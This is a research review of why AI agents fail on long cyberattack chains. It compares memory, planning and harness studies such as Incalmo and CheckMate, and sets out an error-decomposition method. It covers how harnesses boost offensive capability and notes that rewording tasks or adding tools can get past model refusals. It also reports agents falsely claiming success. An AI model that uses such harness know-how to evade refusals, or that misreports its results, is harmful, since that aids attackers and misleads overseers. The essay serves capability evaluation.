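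The most common failure in this study also does not fit any single one of the usual categories. The agents had been told which flaw to use, and many had the right general idea but could not adapt it to the specific target, which takes both technical knowledge and reasoning. Yu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of facts about the flaws does not explain most failures. The agents also often misjudged when to stop. They reported 132 successes, but only 69 were real.

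Even a careful reader of a run's record may misidentify the step where it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. Errors typically first appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 37 of the 88 runs where earlier readers had marked a decisive step, the new analysis found a fault before it. An agent that seems to lack a technique at step 40 may be attempting the wrong step because of something it misrecorded at step 8. Likewise, an agent that seems to have lost track may lack a technique it needed earlier. Testing a cause suggested by the record requires changing what the agent has to work with.

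### The Virginia memory test

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, attempted such a test at the University of Virginia. Many researchers blame forgetting for failures on long tasks, and it was the most common cause of failure in the original evaluation of PentestGPT. The group therefore gave agents a written record of what they had already explored, which they could consult before choosing their next step.

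The study tested two systems on three well-known practice machines. In the older system, a person typed in commands chosen by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. The newer one ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without human help. It took over all three machines in every admitted trial, with or without the extra memory. The older system always solved the easiest machine but never the other two, though it completed about half the steps on each of those.

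| System and target | Measure of effort | Without extra memory | With extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, easiest machine | decisions | 3 | 3 |
| Newer, "Bob" | decisions | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Newer, "Tr0ll" | decisions | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Older, easiest machine | reasoning cycles | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The only sizeable difference is on Tr0ll, and the researchers do not attribute it to the memory. There were only three trials of each kind, and the agents had not been repeating exploration that a memory could have prevented. In the older system, the extra record nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle because the model had to keep updating it.

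The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from extra memory, because in every comparison the agents without it already solved the target each time. The newer system also kept a full database of its findings from the start. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that the forgetting they wanted to prevent never occurred in these trials. Their result shows that extra memory adds overhead and brings no benefit on short tasks. A test of memory needs a task long enough for the agent to forget something.

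The failed runs are more informative, though there are few of them. The group reviewed three in which the older system stalled. Each time, it fixated on one approach although the record contained findings that pointed to a way forward. On Bob, the agent gained a foothold and then spent about six cycles on variations of the same idea. In one run on Tr0ll, it found a folder whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the decoy text inside and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles. In the other Tr0ll run, it forgot some of its earlier analysis and repeated it. It recovered and found a useful clue, but misread it and pursued the misreading until the run ended.

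The agents had the evidence but never formed the right hypothesis from it. The researchers regard this as a failure of planning and commitment. It could also be, at least partly, a failure of knowledge, because recognising what a clue means often depends on having seen something like it before. For example, a technician who has never seen a faulty port setting may not recognise the evidence for one.

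Three further runs used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on a longer target called Enigma, without the extra memory. All three used up their 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. The agents spent nearly all their effort exploring and testing, dividing the same two parts of the target into ever smaller tasks. Two of the final records contain no attempt to break in. The agents never repeated a task with the same objective, and the researchers conclude that the agents were subdividing the problem rather than forgetting it.

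That conclusion is plausible, but the measure behind it would miss one important kind of forgetting. The part of the system that chose the next task received only a few recent findings and any others that the task formally depended on. An agent could therefore lose an early clue, and fail to combine it with a later one, without ever repeating a task. The records also don't show that the model knew a way in, and an agent that doesn't know how to attack a target may well keep exploring it. Running Enigma again with the memory switched on would test whether agents failed because they lost early clues, and the Virginia group names this as the obvious next experiment.

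### A record that restricts the next step

A September 2026 study from Tianjin University, *Staying on the Attack Path*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built Intentest, a system that keeps confirmed facts outside the model and requires every new line of exploration to start from some of them. They compared it with five other systems on web-based capture-the-flag tasks, allowing each system at most 40 rounds of action per task. The reported success rates correspond to 34 tasks.

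Intentest solved 30 of the 34 tasks (88.2 per cent). The next best system, VulnBot, a team of agents that share notes in plain text, solved 15 (44.1 per cent). The gap was widest on the 12 hardest tasks, where Intentest solved nine, VulnBot three and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code none. All six systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so differences between models cannot explain Intentest's lead.

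Intentest's higher success rate might still have come from knowledge supplied by the system, which also has a library of attack patterns drawn from public reports. To test this, the researchers switched off the library's guidance. The agent solved exactly the same tasks but needed more rounds, 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hard tasks it solved. This is good evidence that something other than extra knowledge produced the higher success rate.

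It is less certain whether that something was the structured record. The researchers could not remove the record without rebuilding the whole system, and VulnBot also differs from Intentest in its tools and organisation. They describe their evidence as "corroborating rather than conclusive". Claude Code's score on the hard tasks also calls for caution. It stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds, about half its allowance, but it had been told that some tasks might have no answer and that it could give up.

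The failures support the researchers' explanation. VulnBot sometimes lost track of which machine it was working on and looked for the hidden string on its own computer. In one case, the string appeared in the middle of a long output and the model left it out of its summary. VulnBot also repeated finished stages or declared success before retrieving anything. Intentest had few failures, and their causes were different. The hard ones involved combinations of flaws that required specialist knowledge of particular software, and in the remaining case the agent found the right file but could not get permission to read it. Once an agent keeps better track of its work, missing knowledge seems to become the more visible limit.

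The Tianjin and Virginia results are compatible. The Virginia study added optional notes to agents that were already succeeding, whereas the Tianjin study compared whole systems on tasks that most of them failed. The Virginia notes also left agents free to choose any next step, while Intentest's record limited which steps they could take. If that restriction helped, the gain came as much from planning as from memory, and storing more information would not have produced it.

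### Pairing a model with a classical planner

A classical planner is a program that works out which actions are possible from a list of conditions and effects. For instance, an action that reveals a software version may satisfy the condition for another action. The planner cannot lose an action or miss one whose conditions are met. Wang, Shi and colleagues, who agree with Deng and colleagues about the main limit, used a classical planner to keep the overall plan. A language model chose from the actions the planner listed as possible, carried them out and interpreted the results.

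They compared this system, CheckMate, with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had beaten every earlier system they tried on a set of 120 vulnerable applications. CheckMate raised success rates by more than 20 per cent. On 20 tasks that both could solve, it cost 53 per cent less and took 54 per cent less time. When each system tried the same tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded all three times on every task, and Claude Code did so on 75 per cent of them. This difference in consistency is more telling, because an agent that solves a task on one attempt and fails it on another does not lack the necessary knowledge. Some of Claude Code's failures must therefore have had another cause.

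The records suggest that Claude Code had trouble keeping to a plan. It tended to drop one approach halfway through, start another and return to neither. On one target it took 26 steps, while CheckMate took three. It abandoned a basic scanning tool because of a permission error that it could easily have fixed, and wrote its own replacement.

CheckMate, however, supplied knowledge as well as a plan, because its actions came with ready-made instructions for specialised tools that Claude Code seldom used. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave Claude Code a searchable library describing more than 14,000 such tools, and in another version had it maintain a structured plan of its own. Both changes could make it more efficient, but CheckMate remained the fastest and cheapest, which suggests that the planner contributed something beyond the extra knowledge. The comparison covered only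 20 tasks that every version could solve at least once, so it measures efficiency and consistency rather than the ability to solve harder problems. Most of the targets were also single applications, which offer little chance to move between machines. Although the study is good evidence that language models plan erratically, these limits make it rather weak evidence about long attack chains.

### Newer models have finished longer chains

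Deng and colleagues listed planning across more than ten steps among the problems that remain "regardless of raw model power". Two months later AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had completed all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy.

These results refute the claim in its strong form. Better models could plan across more than ten steps, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy also suggests. Agents also don't seem to need the special machinery that Deng and colleagues built. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up for "The Last Ones" as a standard agent loop with security tools. The model had some help with memory from context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work to make room for more, but it had no separate program to estimate the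 difficulty of each route.

The trend was already visible in Deng and colleagues' own results, where general-purpose systems improved slowly with newer models. Four of the five systems they first tested were general-purpose, and with GPT-4o none of the four took over a machine on GOAD. With GPT-5, each took over one. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, two took over one machine and the other two took over two machines each.

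The diagnosis may still be right for the agents that Deng and colleagues studied, despite the completed runs. Newer agents may succeed because they plan better, which would fit the diagnosis, but they may also know more, and a higher score alone doesn't show which explains the improvement. AISI's description of agents testing hypotheses and combining findings from different systems suggests that better planning was at least part of it.

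Better models may also stop making some planning errors but continue to make others. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by a search program, on general tasks that require software tools. After one attempt at repair, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, still had an invalid plan in 23 per cent of turns, and GPT-5 mini in 4 per cent. But on tasks where the models never produced an invalid plan, the search program led by 9.8 percentage points. Many of the models' valid plans included unnecessary steps or put steps in the wrong order.

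On a cyber range, an agent with a large enough budget can succeed despite that kind of fault. PentestGPT v2 typically spent $28.50 on an attempt at GOAD, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. The networks are too different to compare the agents' skill directly, but an agent that can pay for more wrong attempts has less need to choose well. Poor planning may then waste time and money without causing failure. On a tight budget it can still cause failure, as may have happened to Claude Opus 5 on Enigma.

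Deng and colleagues also named two harder conditions that the completed ranges did not include. One is an operation lasting several weeks, in which the agent must connect findings from separate sessions; by comparison, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days. The other is a defender who plants false clues, so that even an agent that keeps careful records will record false information.

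## The view that the limit lies in the software around the model

A model only produces text, and its harness determines what that text can do. On this view, models can often produce the right next step, at least in outline, but fail because the harness doesn't turn the outline into working commands or keep the results organized. This claim is hard to check because new models and new harnesses tend to be introduced together. Lovelace and colleagues, for instance, changed both between their older and newer systems and say they cannot tell which change explains the better results. The most useful evidence comes from tests that changed the harness and kept the same model.

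### Incalmo

The largest such test is in *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They designed ten by hand, including one based on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, and generated 30 by program. Depending on the network, the agent had to copy certain files or take full control of certain machines, which took between 5 and 104 tasks. All the planted weaknesses were of publicly known kinds, and nobody defended the networks.

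The researchers first gave models a plain command line and a prompt they had written with an expert's help. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. That is a poor score even by a lenient measure, which counted reaching one target in one of five attempts as success. An agent with a one-in-five chance on each attempt would pass about 67 per cent of the time.

The researchers found several possible reasons in the logs of some of these runs. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 per cent of the commands were irrelevant to any working attack, and the agents got the commands wrong in 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks. Old output also piled up in the model's context, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command. The share of irrelevant commands may overstate the problem, because the researchers judged relevance against a solution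 they already had, and an agent without that solution has to try some things that lead nowhere.

Singer and colleagues then put a layer of software, called Incalmo, between the model and the network. The model specifies an action in one of five broad categories, such as exploring a network or moving to another machine, and prewritten programs turn it into commands. The layer also keeps a database of what the agent has found, uses it to suggest possible routes, and maintains contact with machines the agent has taken over.

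| Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks | With a command line | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target | 3 | 37 |
| Did so in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half the targets over five attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every target over five attempts | 0 | 9 |

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost $15 or less. Newer models have long since overtaken Sonnet 4, so the left-hand column is a poor guide to what models can do today. But the difference between the columns still shows that a harness can turn almost complete failure into almost complete success without changing the model.

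Part of that difference came from the designers' knowledge of the test. In its summary of an earlier version of the study, which used ten networks, Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios and that real networks would require new tools.

### Taking the layer apart

Singer and colleagues tested ten models on ten of the networks in an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. With the whole layer in place, each model succeeded on six to nine networks.

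Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with a command line succeeded on two. On the Equifax network, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, copied every database with Incalmo, whereas Sonnet 4 with a command line got a single file. The researchers conclude that the layer matters more than model size. This holds only above some minimum level of ability, because they got no meaningful results from the models with public weights that they tried.

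Without access to the database and the route suggestions, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When the models had to choose from 19 narrower ready-made actions instead of the five broad intentions, none succeeded on any network.

This result looks more like a limit in planning or coordination than a lack of technical knowledge. The 19 actions mirrored the building blocks of the pre-written programs, so much of the technical knowledge was still there, but the models failed to combine the actions. But the cut-down version also did worse than a plain command line, with which Sonnet 4 had succeeded on two of the same ten networks. An agent may do worse with half of a system designed as a whole than with none of it, and if so, the ablation exaggerates what the missing half contributes.

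In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pre-written programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also did the planning. When they replaced all five programs, the system failed on all three networks. When they replaced only one, it could succeed on all three, depending on which one. Compounding failures would produce this pattern. If an attack needs five kinds of task and agents complete each one 70 per cent of the time, they complete all five only about 17 per cent of the time. The agents also had only ten interactions per task, which left little room to recover from a mistake.

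Some failures persisted even with the full layer. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model did not seem to take into account that a network can look different from different places inside it. In other runs it stopped after one target, or never queried the layer for further routes. Haiku 3.5 once took over the same 15 servers twice and lost 35 minutes. The researchers had built the harness partly to prevent such failures to plan or keep track.

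Anthropic later compared Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax network with and without the layer. It concluded that the model could already reason strategically when software handled the details, but lacked specific technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. Without the layer, however, Sonnet 3.5 misjudged its situation and stopped before finding any of the target machines, so the run didn't test its knowledge of how to attack them. The improvement with the layer could therefore reflect a limit in the model's knowledge or in its planning.

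### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, has made a similar argument about much newer models. For *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), the firm had nine American and nine Chinese models attack a live test network. Each model controlled one computer and issued commands one at a time, with no tool menu or other supporting software. The firm scored the models from the network's logs, not from their own reports. It then averaged that score with a second score for finding software flaws without access to the source code.

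Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished reliably. Starting with an employee's stolen login, it gained administrator control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed from outside without a login. The results table is confusing because it lists four models as having reached the final objective. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) infers from the charts that a model had to reach that objective reliably to get full marks.

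Booz Allen then gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, a harness. It reports that the model "rivaled" Mythos and that fairly simple software was enough. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, points out that Sonnet 5 had ranked 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Mythos. Without the harness, it had got no further than initial access.

If Sonnet 5 did match Mythos, the harness enabled it to complete most of the attack. But Booz Allen doesn't report a score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, say how many runs it did, or describe the harness. Its claim that Sonnet 5 "rivaled" Mythos could mean that Sonnet 5 finished every time or that it came close once, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the gap the harness closed.

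Fewer refusals might also explain some of the gain. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out when it has specialised tools or a differently worded task. If Sonnet 5 refused some steps when working alone, the harness may have prevented those refusals without making the model more capable. The firm does not report how often Sonnet 5 refused.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the claim that cheap software makes ordinary models dangerous. Smith's *Booz Allen* (2026), an article in the trade publication ExecutiveBiz, describes a product that the firm launched alongside the report to mislead AI attackers with false leads. The report also calls for binding deadlines by which operators of critical infrastructure must prove that they can withstand such attacks, which would create work for firms like Booz Allen. The claim may well be true, but without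 the underlying figures it is weaker evidence than Incalmo's published ablations.

Booz Allen soon issued a new edition with an addendum that covers newer models and replaces the original ranking where noted. Sanabria interprets the new results as putting GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos, less than a week after the first release. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models and placed three at its top level. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking full control of the network in every attempt, whether or not it started with a login. The firm still tests models without supporting software, so the updated index adds no new evidence about harnesses.

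Anthropic has also observed that the more dangerous people it caught misusing its models stood out for the software they built around the model, which linked separate stages of an attack with little human input. This shows that capable attackers consider such software worth building, but not how much it helps, because people who can build it well probably also know more about breaking into networks.

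### People with chatbots and agents on their own

RAND, an American research organisation, has compared people who had AI help with agents working almost alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 157 people, commissioned by AISI. Participants were split into two groups, one of which could consult models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both groups attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, and almost nobody completed the harder ones.

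The models may still have helped. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. The novices' gain would be substantial if real, but it may be due to chance. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which runs commands itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The agent's prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

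The models may have had enough knowledge all along, and people may have been the bottleneck. One finding from the trial supports this view: AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. It seems to have helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the later steps, which an agent does itself.

However, the models had also changed. The people used models available in August 2025, while the agent ran on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, from 2026. RAND therefore has results for older models advising people and newer models acting as agents, but not for older models acting as agents or newer models advising people. The comparison is good evidence of how much easier these attacks have become for an unskilled user, but it is poor evidence of the reason until someone runs the older models in Claude Code, which would show how much the harness contributed.

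### What an ablation must hold fixed

Suppose the technician with the printing fault gets a tablet that holds the equipment manuals, suggests the next check and records every result, and printing resumes within the hour. The technician may have lacked a fact, a sensible order of work or reliable notes. The tablet supplied all three, so the repair doesn't show which one was missing.

Incalmo combines three kinds of help: pre-written programs supply technical knowledge, route suggestions help with planning, and a database serves as memory. A better experiment would test each kind separately and in combination. Since each can be present or absent, this would require eight versions of the agent. Deng and colleagues tested only four of the eight, adding each kind of help on top of the last.

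Computing effort also has to stay the same when harnesses are compared. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that performance rises with the logarithm of computing effort, so each doubling of effort improves performance by roughly the same amount. A harness that makes extra calls to the model for planning or checking could score higher simply because it uses more tokens.

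A time limit does not solve this problem. Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes per attempt, and a pre-written program can finish in seconds a task that a model might spend many minutes working out command by command. The agent with Incalmo could therefore try more routes in the time available. This helps anyone using the system, but it doesn't show that the model alone could not have found a route.

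Knowledge is harder to keep equal between the agents being compared, because a tool contains its writer's knowledge. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the plain agent the same information in another form. Wang and colleagues did this by giving Claude Code a library of specialised tools when they compared it with CheckMate, so their result is better evidence about planning than Incalmo's.

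The targets must also start in the same condition each time. In RAND's tests, one agent used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Without a full reset between runs, an experimenter could wrongly attribute such savings to a better harness. Refusals can also distort the comparison, since a harness that rewords the task may change whether the model refuses it.

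Even a perfectly controlled ablation can show that a component helped without showing what the agent lacked. A program that suggests routes can help an agent that forgot an earlier finding, because the program works from the stored record. Good notes can likewise help a poor planner by making the next step obvious. The records of the runs can sometimes show which failure a component fixed. Deng and colleagues traced the extra machine gained with memory on GOAD, their simulated company network, to login details that the agent needed and would otherwise have lost. This evidence covers only one machine.

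### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

If better models can do what a harness once did for them, harnesses should help less over time. Anthropic found some sign of this when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only standard tools. The model succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network, where Sonnet 3.5 could not succeed without the harness. On five of the nine networks tested, Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress without the harness. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quoted Anthropic's announcement in January and remarked that models were improving faster than he had expected.

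Other results also suggest that the model itself matters. Deng and colleagues found that the gap between agent designs narrows with newer models, and the strongest models now finish Booz Allen's test without supporting software. Singer and colleagues found that the choice of model hardly matters, but this may hold only when the models use their layer. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared two models on eight scenarios from the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack.

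The clearest comparison of a harness across model sizes comes from robotics. *Gamma* (2026) describes a harness that checks a model's reports against evidence in tasks that depend on memory. It raised a small model's score from 32.3 to 57.4, a gain of 25.1 points, and a larger model's from 51.2 to 66.0, a gain of 14.8. But the harness collected evidence in the same way for both models on only 13 tasks. On those tasks, the small model gained 17.8 points, much closer to the larger model's overall gain.

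There is little sign that the benefit shrank for the larger model when gains are measured as a share of the shortfall from a perfect score. The larger model had less room to improve, and its gain of 14.8 points was about 30 per cent of its shortfall. The small model's gain of 17.8 points on the 13 comparable tasks was about 27 per cent.

Long attack chains distort the comparison even more. Take a chain of 20 equally hard steps, with one try at each, and a harness that always halves the chance of failing a step:

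| Model's failure rate per step | Finishes the chain alone | Finishes with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 90.5% |

The harness does the same thing at every step for all three models, yet it adds about 4 points for the weakest, 24 for the middle one and 9 for the strongest. Testing only the stronger two would suggest that harnesses matter less as models improve, while testing only the weaker two would suggest that they matter more. Measuring the success rate of each step separately would avoid this problem.

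When a model already completes a range every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with Zero Energy, a better harness can save time and money but can't raise the success rate. The effect on weaker models may matter more in practice, particularly models that anyone can download and run without a provider's controls. In its October update, Booz Allen gave one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, a score of 70 for carrying out an attack, while the highest score for an American model was 86. The 70 is for the model working alone, and in September the firm said it did not know how far Chinese or publicly downloadable models could get with a harness designed for them.

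## Separating missing knowledge from poor coordination

Researchers can also change the task while keeping the agent and its harness the same. They can test the agent on each stage of a long task separately, and see whether it does worse on the full task than its results on the stages would predict. Or they can give it information it would otherwise have to find, and see which failures remain.

### Predicting a long task from its stages

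Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, work out the arithmetic of comparing a task with its stages. They had coding agents in mind, but the method suits any task whose stages each have a clear test of success. The researcher prepares a checkpoint for each stage, meaning an intermediate state from which a test can start the agent. Halfway along an attack chain, the checkpoint might be a network where the agent already controls the machines it should have reached by then and holds the logins it should have found. If the agent passes stage $i$ from its checkpoint with probability $q_i$, its predicted success on the whole chain is the product

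$$P_{\text{predicted}} = \prod_i q_i$$

In their example, an agent has four repairs to make to a program. It completes each repair 80 per cent of the time when tested on that repair alone, so it should complete all four about 41 per cent of the time, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Compounding errors alone produce this fall from 80 to 41 per cent, even if the fourth repair is no harder than the first, so the fall by itself does not show that the agent has trouble coordinating long tasks.

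Now suppose the agent completes all four repairs only 10 per cent of the time. Something beyond compounding must be going on, and Peng and colleagues measure it with what they call the horizon residual:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{predicted}}}{P_{\text{observed}}} = \ln\frac{0.41}{0.10} \approx 1.41$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A residual of 1.41 nats means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its stage results predict. A residual of zero means the stage results fully account for the agent's success rate. The residual can also be negative, for example if a long run lets the agent go back and correct a mistake that would have counted as a failure in a test of one stage.

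The logarithm allows a researcher to divide the shortfall among the stages. Let $r_i$ be the success rate at stage $i$ in the full run, counting only runs that got through every earlier stage. Then

$$\Gamma = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Peng and colleagues suppose that the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 nats. A researcher would look first at the third, which contributes most, because the agent completes it 80 per cent of the time in isolation but only about 44 per cent in the full run.

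An agent that passes a stage when started from a checkpoint evidently knows enough for that stage. If it passes every stage this way but completes the full chain far less often than predicted, poor planning or coordination is a better explanation than missing knowledge. If it completes the chain about as often as predicted but one stage has a low success rate, the problem is in that stage, and the agent may well lack knowledge it needs there.

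### Why a positive residual does not identify a cause

That inference has a gap, because a test of one stage has to tell the agent what the stage is. In a full run, the agent has to work that out itself, and it may fail because it lacks the knowledge to recognise what is needed. Peng and colleagues warn that revealing a stage's goal changes what the agent knows, so researchers should not treat it as a simple reset.

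Differences in token budget can also produce a residual between the separate tests and the full run. Four separate tests with 10 million tokens each give the agent 40 million in total, so an agent with only 10 million for the full run may do worse for that reason alone. The agent may also have made its mistake at a different stage from the one where the shortfall appears.

Scoring mistakes also matter, because a test that wrongly passes an agent on some stages makes the prediction for the whole task too high. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, studied a system in which one model plans an intrusion, another carries it out and a third judges whether each part worked. They warn that such agents can complete an attack while misreading the evidence of what happened, and that success rates also leave out how many retries the agent needed. Peng and colleagues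 cite an audit of coding benchmarks in which an AI judge disagreed with purpose-written tests in 1.4 per cent of cases and with tests inherited from the original projects in 32.4 per cent. Errors that frequent could easily outweigh a small residual.

Observing long runs more closely does not necessarily show why they fail. In one benchmark of very long software projects that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs that used context compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9 per cent of the others. Compaction may have removed information the agents needed, but agents that are already failing also tend to produce more text, which makes them more likely to need compaction.

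The same paper describes an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that gives better evidence of a cause. They tested models at the same point in a task, with histories in the same format, and varied only the number of errors in those histories. The models were more accurate after histories with fewer errors. This shows that past errors can make later work harder, though the task was artificial and may be a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

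A residual also needs a lot of data. For independent trials, Peng and colleagues approximate its variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Gamma) \approx \sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1-P_{\text{observed}}}{m_0 P_{\text{observed}}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of trials of stage $i$ and $m_0$ the number of full runs. With ten of each, the residual of 1.41 nats in the example would have a standard error of about 1.0, so the true value could easily be zero. Nine-tenths of that variance comes from the full runs, because ten of them would produce only one success on average. A hundred trials of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.3. AISI's spring results rested on ten attempts per model.

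### Coding agents that inherit their own work

None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed made the whole comparison. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers can easily restore a program to any earlier state and test it.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, where the fixes within each chain affect overlapping code. In one version of the test, the agent started each bug from code that contained the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, it started from the code left by its own earlier attempts. Seven models fixed an average of 58.9 per cent of bugs in the first version and 36.5 per cent in the second. Error compounding cannot explain the difference, because these figures are averages over individual bugs and do not require an agent to fix every bug in a chain.

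The later bugs were not harder than the first. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61.2 per cent of first bugs and 75.9 per cent of third bugs. When it built on its own work, its success rate fell from 62.5 per cent to 28.2 per cent. In the simplest set-up, the models failed 663 times on second and third bugs, and in 318 of those cases the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the inherited code. That is probably too many, because results vary between runs and some agents might have succeeded on a second try with the same inherited code. Even so, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the 318 failures.

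The agents' success on whole chains hardly changed. They fixed every bug in 20.0 per cent of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0 per cent when they built on their own work. The difference is small because an agent that completes a chain has fixed each earlier bug correctly, so it never inherits a failed fix. Building on its own work therefore hurts an agent's results mainly in chains it has already failed.

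GPT-5.5's results also show how a residual can mislead. Multiplying its success rates at the three positions (61.2, 70.4 and 75.9 per cent) gives a predicted chain completion rate of 33 per cent. The model completed 23 per cent when building on its own work, which gives a residual of about 0.37 nats. But it completed only 24 per cent when every bug started from correct code, so nearly all of the residual would remain if inherited code did no harm.

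The most likely explanation is how the chains were chosen. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs, which removed chains with several hard bugs and left many with just one. One hard bug is enough to stop an agent from completing a chain, but it has little effect on the average success rate at each position. Peng and colleagues advise making the prediction separately for each task and then averaging, which avoids this error.

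In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,996 pairs of tests with five coding systems and two models. In each pair, an agent attempted the same later task once from the developers' code and once from its own. Starting from its own code lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. On the first task of each sequence, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

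In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Agents rarely repaired these faults, and their completion rate on the new task was 7.6 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code. The disadvantage disappeared when their own code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 percentage points better starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

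That last comparison is the most relevant to attack chains. A coding agent that fails to fix one bug moves on to the next, but an intruder that fails to get into a machine often cannot take the next step. The large fall in Jin and colleagues' average is therefore weak evidence about a chain in which every step is necessary. However, Pan and colleagues' sequences have only three tasks, and each task starts a new session, so the agents had no long history to lose track of. Pan and colleagues also judged the earlier work with tests, whereas an intruder's notes may contain a mistake that no test would reveal.

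Performance seems to fall further over longer sequences. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents develop seven software projects through 9 to 23 milestones each. Scores were above 80 per cent when agents attempted each milestone separately, but no model scored more than 38.03 per cent when it had to build on its own work throughout. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 per cent. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but broke more and more existing ones.

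The scores of 93.2 and 21.1 are good evidence that long projects go wrong for reasons other than the difficulty of each part. But they give credit for partly finished milestones, so they are not success rates, and converting them into a residual of about 1.5 nats would not measure how much more often an agent fails a whole chain than its stages predict.

### Irregular's single tasks and scenarios

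Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closest among cyber benchmarks to separating stages from whole operations. The company's researchers study a real incident, work out which decisions the attackers faced, and draw an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal with the conditions for each step. They build a new environment around the tree and keep it private, so models cannot have seen it in training. Some environments include simulated employees, and monitoring tools that react to what the agent does.

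The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill. A path is a single branch of the attack tree, which the agent must plan and carry out as a sequence. A campaign is a full simulated attack, where the agent must also choose between several routes and recover when one fails. Irregular records failures such as choosing the wrong branch or losing track of the operation, but acknowledges that its measures of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

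A test close to Peng and colleagues' method would run one agent on a campaign, and then separately on the tasks and paths that make it up. Irregular has not published results from such a test. Its assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives one score for the scenarios, and the scores for individual tasks come from another suite of 22 challenges, which Irregular does not present as stages of the scenarios.

| Average success, from Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
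|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

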